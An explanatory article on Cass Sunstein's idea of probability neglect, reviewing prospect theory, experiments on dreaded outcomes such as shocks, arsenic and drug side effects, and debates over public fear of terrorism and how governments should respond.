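# Probability neglect and Cass Sunstein's account of overreaction to feared catastrophes

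## What is probability neglect?

Probability neglect is the habit of focusing on how good or bad an outcome would be while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it in his 2002 *Yale Law Journal* essay *Probability Neglect*. He used the idea to explain why people, and the governments that answer to them, sometimes spend heavily to guard against frightening but unlikely dangers. The subject belongs to the psychology of risk and behavioral economics, which study how people's choices depart from standard rational choice theory.

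Sunstein's test case involves only money. Suppose someone would pay $100 to remove a 1/1,000 risk of losing $900, and would also pay $100 to remove a 1/100,000 risk of the same loss. Sunstein can accept the first payment on its own as the choice of a very cautious person. He calls the two payments together a serious problem, because the person would pay the same amount to remove a risk that is a hundred times smaller.

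### Why payment should follow probability

The usual standard for such choices is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1/1,000 risk of losing $900 has an expected value of minus 90 cents. At 1/100,000, the expected loss is less than one cent.

A rational person doesn't have to pay exactly the expected value. People may dislike risk, and a $900 loss may hurt some of them far more than others. Economists allow for this by replacing dollars with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, illustrate the method with a traveler deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of sun is 0.6 and the chance of rain is 0.4. Carrying the umbrella is worth 1 in either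 case, so its expected utility is 1.0. Leaving it at home is worth 2 in the sun and 0 in the rain, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. The traveler should leave it at home because that option has the higher expected utility.

The same arithmetic shows why it is a mistake to pay $100 in both cases. If *L* is the harm of losing the $900 and *p* is its probability, removing the risk is worth *p* × *L*. *L* already includes the person's dread of the loss, however strong, and is the same in both cases, so only *p* differs. As long as the payment is small relative to the person's wealth, a hundredfold drop in *p* should reduce the payment from $100 to about $1. This is why economists expect willingness to pay (the most a person says they would pay to avoid a risk) to be nearly proportional to the size of the risk reduction.

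### What prospect theory already explained

Psychologists knew well before 2002 that people do not treat probabilities this way. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose among gambles, keeps the multiplication but replaces the probabilities. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman consider a gamble that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q*. Its overall value is

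π(*p*)*v*(*x*) + π(*q*)*v*(*y*)

where *v* is the value the person places on an outcome and π is the weight that a probability receives in the choice. The curve that turns probabilities into weights is the probability weighting function. For most people it lies above the true probability when the probability is small, and below it when the probability is moderate or large. They act as though rare events were more common than they are, even when they know the exact odds. This helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

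The curve is also steep near zero, which produces the certainty effect. People will pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount. In Sunstein's example, people are much less enthusiastic about cutting a risk from 0.04 to 0.03 than about cutting it from 0.01 to zero.

How much of the test case does this explain? One common form of the curve, from Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, is

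*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

with median values among their participants of δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44. According to a calculation in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), these values give a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 0.002, or 2,000 times its true size. If Sunstein's two risks go through the same formula, a person who pays $100 to remove the 1/1,000 risk should pay about $14 to remove the 1/100,000 risk. That is a long way from $1, but it is not $100 either. It is also an extrapolation, since by the same paper's account researchers have not measured the weights of probabilities below 1%.

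Sunstein grants that one could easily see prospect theory as describing a form of probability neglect, but he adds a role for emotion. In the formula above, the weight depends only on the probability, so a 1% chance of a small fine and a 1% chance of something horrible get the same weight. Sunstein argues that the weight also depends on how the outcome makes people feel. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, he and the economist Richard Zeckhauser write that when two risks involve the same dreadful possibility, people may pay nearly the same to eliminate either one, even if one is 20 times as likely as the other.

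### Calm insensitivity and strong emotion

The 2002 essay makes two claims that need different evidence: that people barely distinguish among small probabilities even when calm, and that strong emotion makes them attend to probability still less.

The evidence that people are insensitive to probability even when calm comes mostly from surveys. Sunstein takes his most striking figures from *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001), which reports people's answers to questions about accidents at a chemical facility. By his report, the average amount that people would pay for insurance was the same for risks of 1/100,000, 1/1,000,000 and 1/10,000,000, and about the same for risks of 1/650, 1/6,300 and 1/68,000. Even prospect theory's weighting function, extrapolated to such low probabilities, implies that payments should fall more than sevenfold between 1/100,000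 and 1/10,000,000, so these answers varied less than the theory would suggest.

Part of this can be explained without assuming that people ignore probability. Each respondent saw only one of the risks, and few people have any sense of whether 1/100,000 is a lot. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with deaths in car accidents, to judge how safe one plant is relative to another.

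People still seem to give too little weight to probability when they see several risks side by side. Sunstein cites a 1995 study of road injuries by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, in which respondents considered risk reductions of different sizes. They would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12/100,000 than to cut it by 4/100,000. If their payments had been proportional, they would have paid three times as much for the larger reduction. In an earlier survey by Jones-Lee's group, more than 40% of respondents did not change their payment when the risk of death changed by a large amount. In a study of hazardous waste, Kerry Smith and William Desvousges even found that people were willing to pay less as the stated risk reduction increased.

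These are all answers to hypothetical questions, and Sunstein acknowledges that behavior can differ from survey answers. Car prices vary with the probability of serious harm in an accident, and risky jobs tend to pay more. He suggests that a minority of attentive buyers and workers may be enough to move prices and wages, even if most people ignore the differences between small risks.

The claim about emotion is stronger because it is not limited to very small probabilities. Sunstein's leading evidence is a study in which people would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as to avoid a 99% chance. People understand the difference between 1% and 99%, so unfamiliar numbers cannot explain this result. The Kunreuther and Jones-Lee surveys, even if sound, lend little support to the claim about emotion, because a person can be bad at telling 1/100,000 from 1/1,000,000 without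 being frightened of either.

In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) report an insurance experiment with large sums at stake. When the probability of loss was ambiguous, worry influenced what people would pay much more than subjective probability did. Raising the probability of loss by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect. However, some of this insensitivity may have been reasonable, because participants had less information than a stated probability would have given them.

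Sunstein writes that large differences in probability often change what people do, but when emotions are strong, they do so by much less than standard theory predicts. He also expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can easily see what they lose by ignoring it. Frequent flyers, for example, are willing to give up less money and waiting time than other travelers to reduce the small risk of an airplane disaster.

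### How neglect differs from the availability heuristic

Probability neglect is easy to confuse with the better-known availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied this heuristic by asking people how often various causes of death occur. People guessed that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes. In general, they overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated undramatic ones.

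Those people tried to answer a question about probability and got it wrong, whereas someone who neglects probability may have the right answer and not use it. Sunstein's example is a traveler who, after a plane crash, admits that the statistical risk of flying is exceedingly small but takes the train anyway. Accurate statistics should reassure someone who has overestimated a risk, but they may not reassure someone who was never relying on an estimate.

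Probability neglect is fairly easy to separate from availability in a laboratory. The experimenter states the probability, so participants don't have to estimate it, and then varies it to see whether their response changes. Outside the laboratory, people rarely have a stated probability, and the events that make a danger easy to recall also make it frightening. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe both effects in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011): fearsome risks come readily to mind, so people overestimate them, and fear also leads people to disregard probability. Purchases of earthquake insurance, for instance, jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. Sunstein attributes this to availability, but neglect would produce much the same pattern, since a recent earthquake is also easier to picture and to dread.

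Experts have attributed fear of nuclear power both to probability neglect and to a belief that accidents are likely. Sunstein lists nuclear power among the cases in which neglect explains much of the public's alarm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had earlier suggested, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), that critics of nuclear power think a catastrophic accident is quite likely because the news covers breakdowns and not the days when plants run normally. Asking the critics for their estimates would help to settle the matter, but not completely, because people can repeat an official figure without believing it.

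### When neglect produces indifference

Sunstein's account covers underreaction as well as overreaction. He argues that people tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and then ignore differences of degree within each group. They ignore a risk they consider safe, even if it is not trivial over a lifetime, but may react strongly to a slightly larger one that they consider unsafe.

Insurance experiments show this split. In work by Gary McClelland and colleagues, which Sunstein cites, people offered little or nothing for coverage when the probability of loss was below a certain threshold, and much more than the expected loss when it was above. Schade and colleagues saw a similar divide among individuals. Many would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. The average for such a group can hide this divide, since hardly anyone would pay close to that amount.

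Sunstein's most memorable example is less well supported. He reports that 90% of people said they would not wear seat belts when told that the risk of being killed was only 0.00000025 per trip. His source is a textbook, and the finding probably comes from a study in the 1978 seat-belt paper. In that study, Slovic and colleagues gave 41 people the odds of death and injury on a single trip, together with a statement that seat belts were "just not necessary." Only four thought the information would change their use of belts. So about 90% expected to carry on as before, which is not the same as 90% refusing to wear belts. The statement about belts also makes it hard to know what effect the odds alone would have had.

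The other participants saw the odds over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving. Over that period, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. These participants also read a statement in favor of seat belts, and 39% of them expected to wear one more often. The danger of driving was the same for both groups, but adding it up over a lifetime seems to have made some people stop seeing driving as safe.

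It is debatable whether this kind of indifference is probability neglect. A driver who ignores a risk because it is tiny has paid attention to its probability, if only crudely. Slovic and colleagues argued that probability influences protective behavior more than the size of the possible harm does. In one of their experiments, people playing a farm-management game could insure against hazards with equal expected losses. While 73% insured against a 0.25 chance of losing $1,980, 33% insured against a 0.002 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. If anything, these players neglected the size of the loss. Sunstein's broader use of the term makes sense only if "neglect" includes ignoring differences in probability, as well as ignoring probability altogether.

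### "Quasi-rational" behavior and the order of the works

Sunstein calls probability neglect "quasi-rational," a term he borrows from the economist Richard Thaler. He argues that treating a 1% chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance is not fully rational, but ignoring the numbers is not always foolish. Finding out the probability of an obscure harm takes time and effort, and a single person loses little by treating a 1/500,000 risk as zero. A regulator's position is different, because the same risk spread over 200 million people means about 400 cases. Sunstein also makes an exception for uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. In that situation, he says, people might do well to focus on the worst case.

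Sunstein developed the idea over several works. In 2001 he drafted *The Laws of Fear*, a review essay on Slovic's research that is separate from his later book of almost the same name. The *Yale Law Journal* essay followed in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and set out the concept in full. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) applied it to terrorism and argued that public fear is itself a harm, which governments should reduce when the benefits justify it. The book *Laws of Fear* (2005) grew out of lectures he gave at Cambridge in 2004 and reuses some of the earlier material. Its chapter on worst-case scenarios, for example, opens with the same hazardous-waste problem as the 2002 essay.

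In the book, probability neglect plays a smaller part in a larger argument. Sunstein now criticizes the precautionary principle, which in its strong form calls for regulation of a possible serious harm even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In the chapter *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, he gives five reasons why people find guidance in the principle: probability neglect, the availability heuristic, a dislike of losses from the status quo, a belief that nature is benevolent, and a failure to see that intervening against one risk can create another.

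## Do vivid, dreaded outcomes swamp probability in experiments?

If strong emotion makes people attend less to probability, the same change in the odds should matter less when an outcome is frightening than when it is dull. Testing this requires varying both the odds and the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee did so in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), comparing affect-rich outcomes, which arouse strong feeling, with affect-poor ones such as a small fine. Sunstein relies on the paper's electric-shock result.

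### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked other people about a $20 penalty instead. Each person considered only one probability of the bad outcome, either 1%, 99% or 100%. Sunstein reports that the median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at 1% to $18 at 99%, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

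According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, the median payment to avoid a certain shock was $19.86. Raising the chance of a shock from 99% to 100% therefore added almost $10, while raising it from 1% to 99% added $3. People who ignored probability altogether would have paid about the same at all three probabilities.

Dividing each payment by the payment when the outcome is certain gives a rough estimate of the weight people put on each probability. For the shock, the weights are about 0.35 at 1% and 0.50 at 99%. For the penalty, they are 0.05 and 0.90, assuming people would pay $20 to avoid a sure $20 loss. In Gonzalez and Wu's formula for the probability weighting function, γ controls how strongly the weight responds to probability between 0% and 100%. When γ is zero, every probability in between gets the same weight. Fitting the formula to these payments gives a γ of about 0.56 for the penalty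 and 0.07 for the shock, so the shock's curve is nearly flat in the middle and jumps at both ends.

Rottenstreich and Hsee made a similar claim. They argued that the weighting function is "more S-shaped" for affect-rich outcomes, so people react more when a probability moves away from impossibility or certainty, and less to changes in between. Unlike standard prospect theory, their version lets the weight depend on the outcome, but it still assumes that people weight probabilities. "Probability neglect" describes the flat middle of their curve well, but not the jump at certainty.

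Sunstein and Zeckhauser later asked Harvard law students how much they would demand to accept a shock. The experiment would go ahead if a student's price was below the amount on offer, so students had a reason to answer honestly. For a shock after that day's class, the median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 if it was certain and $50 if it had a 1% chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prediction that a year of anxious waiting would raise the price also failed.

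Each group had only 12 to 23 students, but the odds differed by a factor of 100, so a difference should show up even in groups this small if prices are anywhere near proportional to probability. However, the study had no dull outcome for comparison, so it can't show that emotion was the cause. Part of the price may also have covered the nuisance of taking part, which is much the same whatever the odds.

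People who had already felt the shocks behaved more conventionally. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave real shocks to 37 people, who then made 60 choices between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but more likely one. The researchers fitted a probability-weighting curve with a parameter that equals 1 when there is no distortion and is lower when there is more. The median was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman had found for imaginary losses of money, so pain did not seem to distort the curve any further.

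This result has limits too. The lowest probability was 1/6, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare events. Before choosing, participants had sat through 120 trials with possible shocks, which may have made the shocks less frightening. Berns and colleagues observed choices for only 60 of the 190 possible pairs of gambles. They filled in the rest by assuming that people would pick the milder and less likely shock, which builds some sensitivity to probability into the estimate.

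People's feelings may not respond to probability even when their choices do. Sunstein cites experiments in which people waited for a shock while researchers measured their bodily reactions. The stated strength of the shock affected those reactions, but its probability did not. In a related study of risky investments, probability changed how much people would pay but had little effect on how much they worried.

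### Arsenic and a gruesome description

A shock and a fine differ in many ways besides the feelings they arouse. Sunstein's own experiment kept the outcome the same and changed only its description. He told 83 University of Chicago law students that arsenic in drinking water posed a risk of cancer, and asked for the most they would pay to remove that risk. Each student saw one of four versions of the question. The risk was either 1/1,000,000 or 1/100,000, and the question either simply mentioned cancer or called it "very gruesome and intensely painful" and described it eating away at the internal organs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment at Harvard in 2008 with 67 students.

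| Students and description | Mean payment at 1/1,000,000 | Mean payment at 1/100,000 | Ratio | Dollars per cancer case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71.25 | $194.44 | 2.7 | $71 million and $19 million |
| Chicago, gruesome | $132.95 | $241.30 | 1.8 | $133 million and $24 million |
| Harvard, plain | $59.21 | $241.25 | 4.1 | $59 million and $24 million |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211.67 | $250.00 | 1.2 | $212 million and $25 million |

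The last column divides each payment by the risk it would remove. If people paid in proportion to the risk, that figure would be the same for both risks and the larger payment would be ten times the smaller. No group came close to that ratio. In Chicago, making the risk ten times larger only about doubled the mean payment across both descriptions, from $104 to $221. That increase was statistically significant, but it shows the same weak response to small probabilities seen in surveys when people are calm.

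The evidence that emotion further weakens the response to probability is much less secure. In Chicago, the larger risk raised what people would pay by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one, but the dollar increases were nearly equal, at $123 and $108. Percentages are arguably the better measure, because a worse death should raise what people would pay by the same factor at either risk. Sunstein calls the result "highly suggestive," but the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant.

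The answer form may also have produced some of the pattern. Students could choose $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or "$800 or more." A student who thought avoiding a cancer case was worth $10 million should have paid $10 to remove the smaller risk, but the form had nothing between $0 and $25. The form also had no specific amounts above $800. This could have affected the gruesome group more, because ten times its $133 is $1,330, while ten times the plain group's $71 is about $710. If many students in the gruesome group wanted to pay more than $800, the form would have made them look less sensitive to probability than they were.

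The Harvard results fit Sunstein's prediction better. With the plain description, students paid about four times as much to remove the larger risk as the smaller one. With the gruesome description, they paid only 18% more on average, and the median payment was higher for the smaller risk ($200) than for the larger one ($100). Sunstein and Zeckhauser report that probability made a significantly larger difference with the plain description. The gruesome wording had almost no effect on payments for the larger risk, but it more than tripled payments for the smaller one.

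This result doesn't establish that probability made no difference to the students who read the gruesome description, because those two groups had only 13 and 15 members. In a group of 13, one student who ticks $800 instead of $100 raises the mean by $54, which is more than the $38 gap between the groups. The true ratio could therefore be well above 1.2. The two experiments point in the same direction, which adds some support, but they used the same answer form and so share its problems.

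### Outrage about nuclear waste

Anger may have a similar effect to fear. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared radiation from nuclear waste, which someone else imposes on a community, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, people responded differently to radon risks of 1/100,000 and 1/1,000,000, but not to nuclear-waste risks of the same sizes. When the risks were identical, people saw nuclear waste as more threatening and were more inclined to act against it. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After researchers explained the risk by comparing it with normal levels, outrage still had nearly the same effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

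These comparisons also show that people did respond to very large differences in risk. Sandman's group measured perceived threat and intentions, so the results don't show how people would trade money against probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention another possible explanation, that people want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that would not depend much on probability. A person who objects to a company exposing the neighborhood to radiation may understand the odds and consider the exposure wrong at any level.

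### Do attractive outcomes have the same effect?

Rottenstreich and Hsee's theory covers pleasant outcomes as well as frightening ones. In one study, they compared preferences for two prizes, money (affect-poor) and a kiss (affect-rich). People preferred the money when they could have either prize for certain, but the kiss when the chance of winning was low. This is what the theory predicts if people give extra weight to a small chance of something exciting.

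A much larger test did not reproduce this result. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project to replicate published findings in psychology, repeated the kiss study but not the shock study. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples, and each of its 28 studies was given to about half of the samples. In the kiss study, the difference was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction to the prediction. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists no other attempt to replicate the paper's studies.

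The failure counts against the general claim that any strong feeling distorts the weighting function. It leaves open whether dread does, the question that matters most for Sunstein's account.

### Matching side effects to money

A fair comparison needs a frightening outcome and a dull one that are equally bad for the person choosing. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) tried to match the two for each participant. First, 40 students in Basel said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the amount the student had named.

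Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, an expected loss of 3 francs. Another has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, an expected loss of 2.50 francs, so the student should choose the second drug. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome would choose the first, because fever is less bad. This choice follows the maximin rule, which psychologists call "minimax" when it applies to losses.

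Students chose the option with the higher expected value 61.0% of the time when the outcomes were money, but only 49.4% of the time when they were side effects. They reversed their choice in 46.4% of the matched pairs. In a third study, with 96 students, the share choosing the option with the higher expected value fell from 71.7% to 56.7%.

Pachur and colleagues then checked which rule best fitted each student's choices. In the first study, expected value best fitted 60% of students when the choices involved money, but only 30% when they involved side effects. The share best fitted by the maximin rule rose from 5% to 45%. The shift was larger in the third study, where maximin's share rose from 21% to 76%. The share of students who seemed to be guessing did not rise in either study, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

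The third study also hid the probabilities and outcomes behind boxes on a screen and recorded how often students clicked to see them. In problems about money, students clicked on outcomes 5.6 times and on probabilities 5.5 times per problem, compared with 4.5 and 4.0 times in problems about side effects. The probabilities' share of all clicks therefore fell only from about 50% to 47%. Even the students whose choices maximin fitted best opened the probability boxes more than four times per problem, so they did notice the probabilities, though they may have disregarded them after reading them.

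Part of the gap could come from the matching, which assumes that a student who would pay 50 francs to avoid memory loss considers it exactly as bad as losing 50 francs. In the first study, the median payments were 50 francs for memory loss and 10 francs for fatigue. If memory loss is far more than five times as bad as fatigue, a student who accepts a higher chance of fatigue to avoid memory loss may be weighing probability and harm sensibly. Pachur and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the payments with ratings of how upset each side effect would make the student. But those ratings ran only from 1 to 10, with memory loss at 9.5 and fatigue at 4.1, so they may also understate the difference.

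### Distorted weighting or neglect?

People who use maximin ignore probability completely, whereas in Rottenstreich and Hsee's theory they weight it in a distorted way. Pachur and colleagues fitted both accounts to their students' combined choices. For side effects, the two did about equally well, because the best-fitting γ was 0.001, which makes the weighting function so flat that its predictions are almost the same as maximin's.

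Their second study used pleasant outcomes, such as a sauna or a sea view at a hotel. People again chose the option with the higher expected value less often than they did for money. But γ was about 0.6 for both the hotel features and money, and prospect theory fitted the hotel choices better than a rule that ignores probability. Like the failed replication of the kiss study, this suggests that pleasant feelings do not flatten the weighting function.

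Pooling people's choices can hide differences between them, so Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 students more problems and fitted the models to each student separately. For money, prospect theory best described more than 90% of students. For side effects, it best described 29% of the students who saw only the side effects' names, and maximin best described 31%. Neither model described the remaining 40% better than chance.

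In the prospect theory estimates, the average γ, which measures sensitivity to probability, fell from 0.49 for money to 0.34 for side effects. Participants were therefore less sensitive to the probability of side effects, but they still responded to it. The whole probability weighting curve was also higher for side effects. On the average curves, a 1% chance of a side effect gets a weight of about 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a 1% chance of losing money.

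Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov suggested that a difference in format, not emotion, explains such results, because people can multiply 20 francs by 10% but cannot easily multiply insomnia by 10%. To test this, Suter and colleagues showed half of the students the money value of each side effect next to its name, which made almost no difference to their choices.

Suter and colleagues also compared side effects with each other and monetary losses with each other. In both cases, participants were less sensitive to probability when the outcomes were more upsetting. But the more upsetting monetary losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so the size of the loss may explain the difference for money just as well as emotion does.

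The two accounts suggest different remedies. Pachur and colleagues note that if people give too much weight to small probabilities, it may help to draw less attention to them, but if people ignore probabilities, it may help to make them more prominent, for example with rows of icons that show the odds. Since each account fitted roughly a third of Suter's students, and neither fitted the rest, a single approach is unlikely to work for everyone.

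## Does probability neglect explain public overreaction, and what should governments do about it?

In a public scare, people usually react to one danger at one level of risk, so it is harder to tell whether they are ignoring probability than it is in an experiment. Sunstein argues that they often are, and that the law reflects this neglect.

### From an attack to a new law

Sunstein set out this argument in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), building on his 2002 essay. An attack gives people a vivid, frightening picture of what could happen to them, and they neglect the probability of another attack. Public fear can then greatly exceed the expected harm. Sunstein writes that terrorists show a "working knowledge" of probability neglect, since a few attacks can frighten millions of people. Those people worry more about terrorism than about larger everyday risks, and they ask the government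 for protection. Officials respond to voters, so they can end up making rules without regard to probability, and these rules may be unjustified or even counterproductive.

One of Sunstein's examples is a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for flight insurance against all causes. The broader policy must be worth at least as much, because it covers terrorism too. Sunstein thinks the word "terrorism" makes people think of disaster rather than its probability. But the word could also make an attack seem more likely.

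Fear also spreads from person to person. In "Fear as Wildfire," a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that when people neglect probability, the alarm of others is probably playing a role. News coverage helps spread fear. Sunstein found 940 news references to shark attacks in the month before September 4, 2001, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Officials eventually adopted new rules.

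### The Washington snipers

In the fall of 2002, two snipers killed ten people, chosen at random, in the Washington, D.C. area, and millions of others changed how they lived. According to getAbstract's summary of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason*, schools canceled outdoor activities and restaurants removed their outdoor seating. Some people bought body armor or avoided health clubs with windows.

If 5 million people were at risk, the average resident's chance of being killed was 1 in 500,000 over the whole episode. The summary puts the daily risk at about one in a million, assuming the snipers planned to shoot one person every three days. But those assumptions give a daily risk of 1 in 15 million, which makes Sunstein's point stronger. The summary also says that driving 100 miles is more dangerous than a one-in-a-million risk. By that comparison, the snipers were no more dangerous to the average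 resident over the whole episode than driving about 200 miles.

The same figures give a rough idea of which precautions were worthwhile. American regulators value preventing a death at around $10 million, the value Sunstein used in 2020. At that rate, removing one day's risk of 1 in 15 million is worth about 67 cents per person. Walking quickly across a parking lot may cost less than that, but body armor and a canceled ball game almost certainly cost more.

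These calculations rely on hindsight. At the time, nobody knew how long the attacks would last or whether the snipers would start shooting more often. The average also understates the risk to people who spent a lot of time outdoors. But even if the risk had been ten times higher, removing it for a day would have been worth less than $7.

Many of the precautions therefore look excessive, but this does not show that people neglected probability. They may have greatly overestimated the danger, or taken the precautions for peace of mind.

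Sunstein's other cases raise similar doubts. By his count, the anthrax letters of October 2001 killed four people and made about a dozen others ill. He calls both the public's fear and the scale of the response disproportionate. Yet he also says extensive precautions may have been justified, because institutions faced an unknown probability of a major health problem. If the probability was unknown, a proportionate response is difficult to define.

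At Love Canal, a community in New York State with abandoned hazardous waste, the local health department publicized controlled studies that found little evidence of harm. This did not reassure residents, and seemed to frighten some of them more. The government then created an aggressive program for cleaning up such sites, without examining how likely they were to make people ill. Sunstein reasons that availability is a less likely explanation when people have information about probability and ignore it. But the residents may have disregarded the figures because they distrusted the health department, while still caring a great deal about the odds.

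### What did people think the risk was?

If people demand protection because they overestimate a risk, we may not need probability neglect to explain their behavior. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) provide some of the best evidence on this in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. In November 2001, they asked a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans to judge their chances of experiencing various events in the next 12 months, including being hurt in a terrorist attack.

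| Where respondents lived | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Share answering exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 miles of the World Trade Center | 30.6% | 30.7% | 43.6% |
| Farther away | 19.7% | 10.0% | 19.9% |

Even the lowest of these estimates is extremely high. If 10% of Americans had been hurt in attacks over the next year, that would have been more than 28 million people. Respondents thought other people were in still greater danger, putting the average American's risk at 48% (Vedantam, 2003, *More Afraid Than We Should Be*).

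Someone who really believes there is a 10% chance of being hurt has good reason to want expensive protection. This fits the availability heuristic better than probability neglect, Sunstein's main explanation. In *Fear and Liberty* (2004), he names both as sources of unjustified restrictions on civil liberties.

The estimates may not reflect real beliefs, though. Fischhoff and colleagues suggest that many people who answered 50% meant "I don't know" or did not want to think about the subject. Others may have picked a high number to express their fear. The researchers had also deliberately stirred up respondents' emotions before asking for estimates. They caution that, without a formal analysis of the risk in November 2001, nobody can say whose estimates were soundest given what people knew then.

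The survey included an experiment on emotion, which Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Some respondents wrote about what made them afraid and then saw a report about anthrax and bioterrorism. Others wrote about what made them angry and then saw people celebrating the attacks. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite.

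This complicates Sunstein's account, in which strong emotion makes people pay less attention to probability. In this experiment, emotion changed people's estimates of the probability. Both effects could occur at once, but the survey can't show whether they did. Finding out would require giving equally frightened people different odds and seeing whether their plans changed.

### Values that death counts leave out

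People may also accept the experts' numbers and still disagree about what to do. Paul Slovic, the psychologist whose work Sunstein draws on, argues that experts mostly count deaths, while ordinary people also care about whether a risk is voluntary, controllable, fairly distributed or especially dreaded. Defenders of this view say the public has a "rival rationality," and Slovic writes that experts and the public must respect each other's insights.

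Sunstein accepts part of this. For example, he thinks governments should make special efforts to reduce a risk that falls mainly on poor people. But he doubts that different values explain most of the disagreement. He says probability neglect is a large part of why ordinary people worry far more than experts about sharks, nuclear power or terrorism.

Expected value reasoning partly supports Sunstein. Even someone who considers a death from terrorism five times as bad as a death on the road should pay far less to eliminate a tiny chance of a death from terrorism than a large one.

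Public scares rarely let researchers observe how the same people respond to a larger or smaller probability of the same harm. People fear terrorism more than driving, but the two differ in many ways besides their probability, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether people are neglecting probability or just strongly dislike being attacked.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) went further in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of *Laws of Fear*, arguing that Sunstein had overlooked "cultural cognition," the tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce one's view of how society should be. They called his picture of the public the "irrational weigher" model and proposed instead a "cultural evaluator" model, which they said better explains why individuals differ about risk, why experts disagree with one another, and why political fights over risk are so intense.

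The two models lead to different views of expert agencies. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan described Sunstein's remedy as moving power from a public that relies on quick intuition to experts who reason deliberately. This should make the law more accurate if public fears are errors, but if they express values, it also removes those values from the law. Kahan and colleagues conceded that removing them might be the best defense of Sunstein's program, since it could keep the law out of a divisive struggle over whose culture the government endorses.

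In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to gather and process information. People take many of their beliefs from those around them, and a belief about a risk can be mistaken even if a whole community shares it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic replied that cultural worldviews also pervade experts' judgments of risk. They argued that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning.

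Both sides are partly right. The number of people a waste site will kill is a factual question, and cultural commitments don't change the answer. But someone who gets that number wrong may also have a legitimate view about who should be allowed to impose risks on whom. One way for officials to separate the factual error from that view is to ask whether the person would still object after accepting the experts' estimate, but they won't ask if they assume that every objection is an error.

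Cultural cognition is also better at explaining why groups disagree than why nearly everyone in a city becomes frightened at once. The November 2001 survey contains some evidence of both patterns. Far from New York, women gave higher estimates than men on all five questions about terrorism, but within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, men and women gave similar answers, averaging 37% and 42% respectively. Fischhoff and colleagues suggest that the intensity of events outweighed the usual differences among those closest to the attacks.

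### Fear as a cost

Sunstein argues that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. In his view, fear is a harm in itself, because it is unpleasant to live with, and it causes further harm through what he calls "ripple effects," as people change their behavior and take wasteful precautions. He rejects both a technocratic approach, which might ignore such a fear because the danger is small, and a populist one, which might act on it because voters want action.

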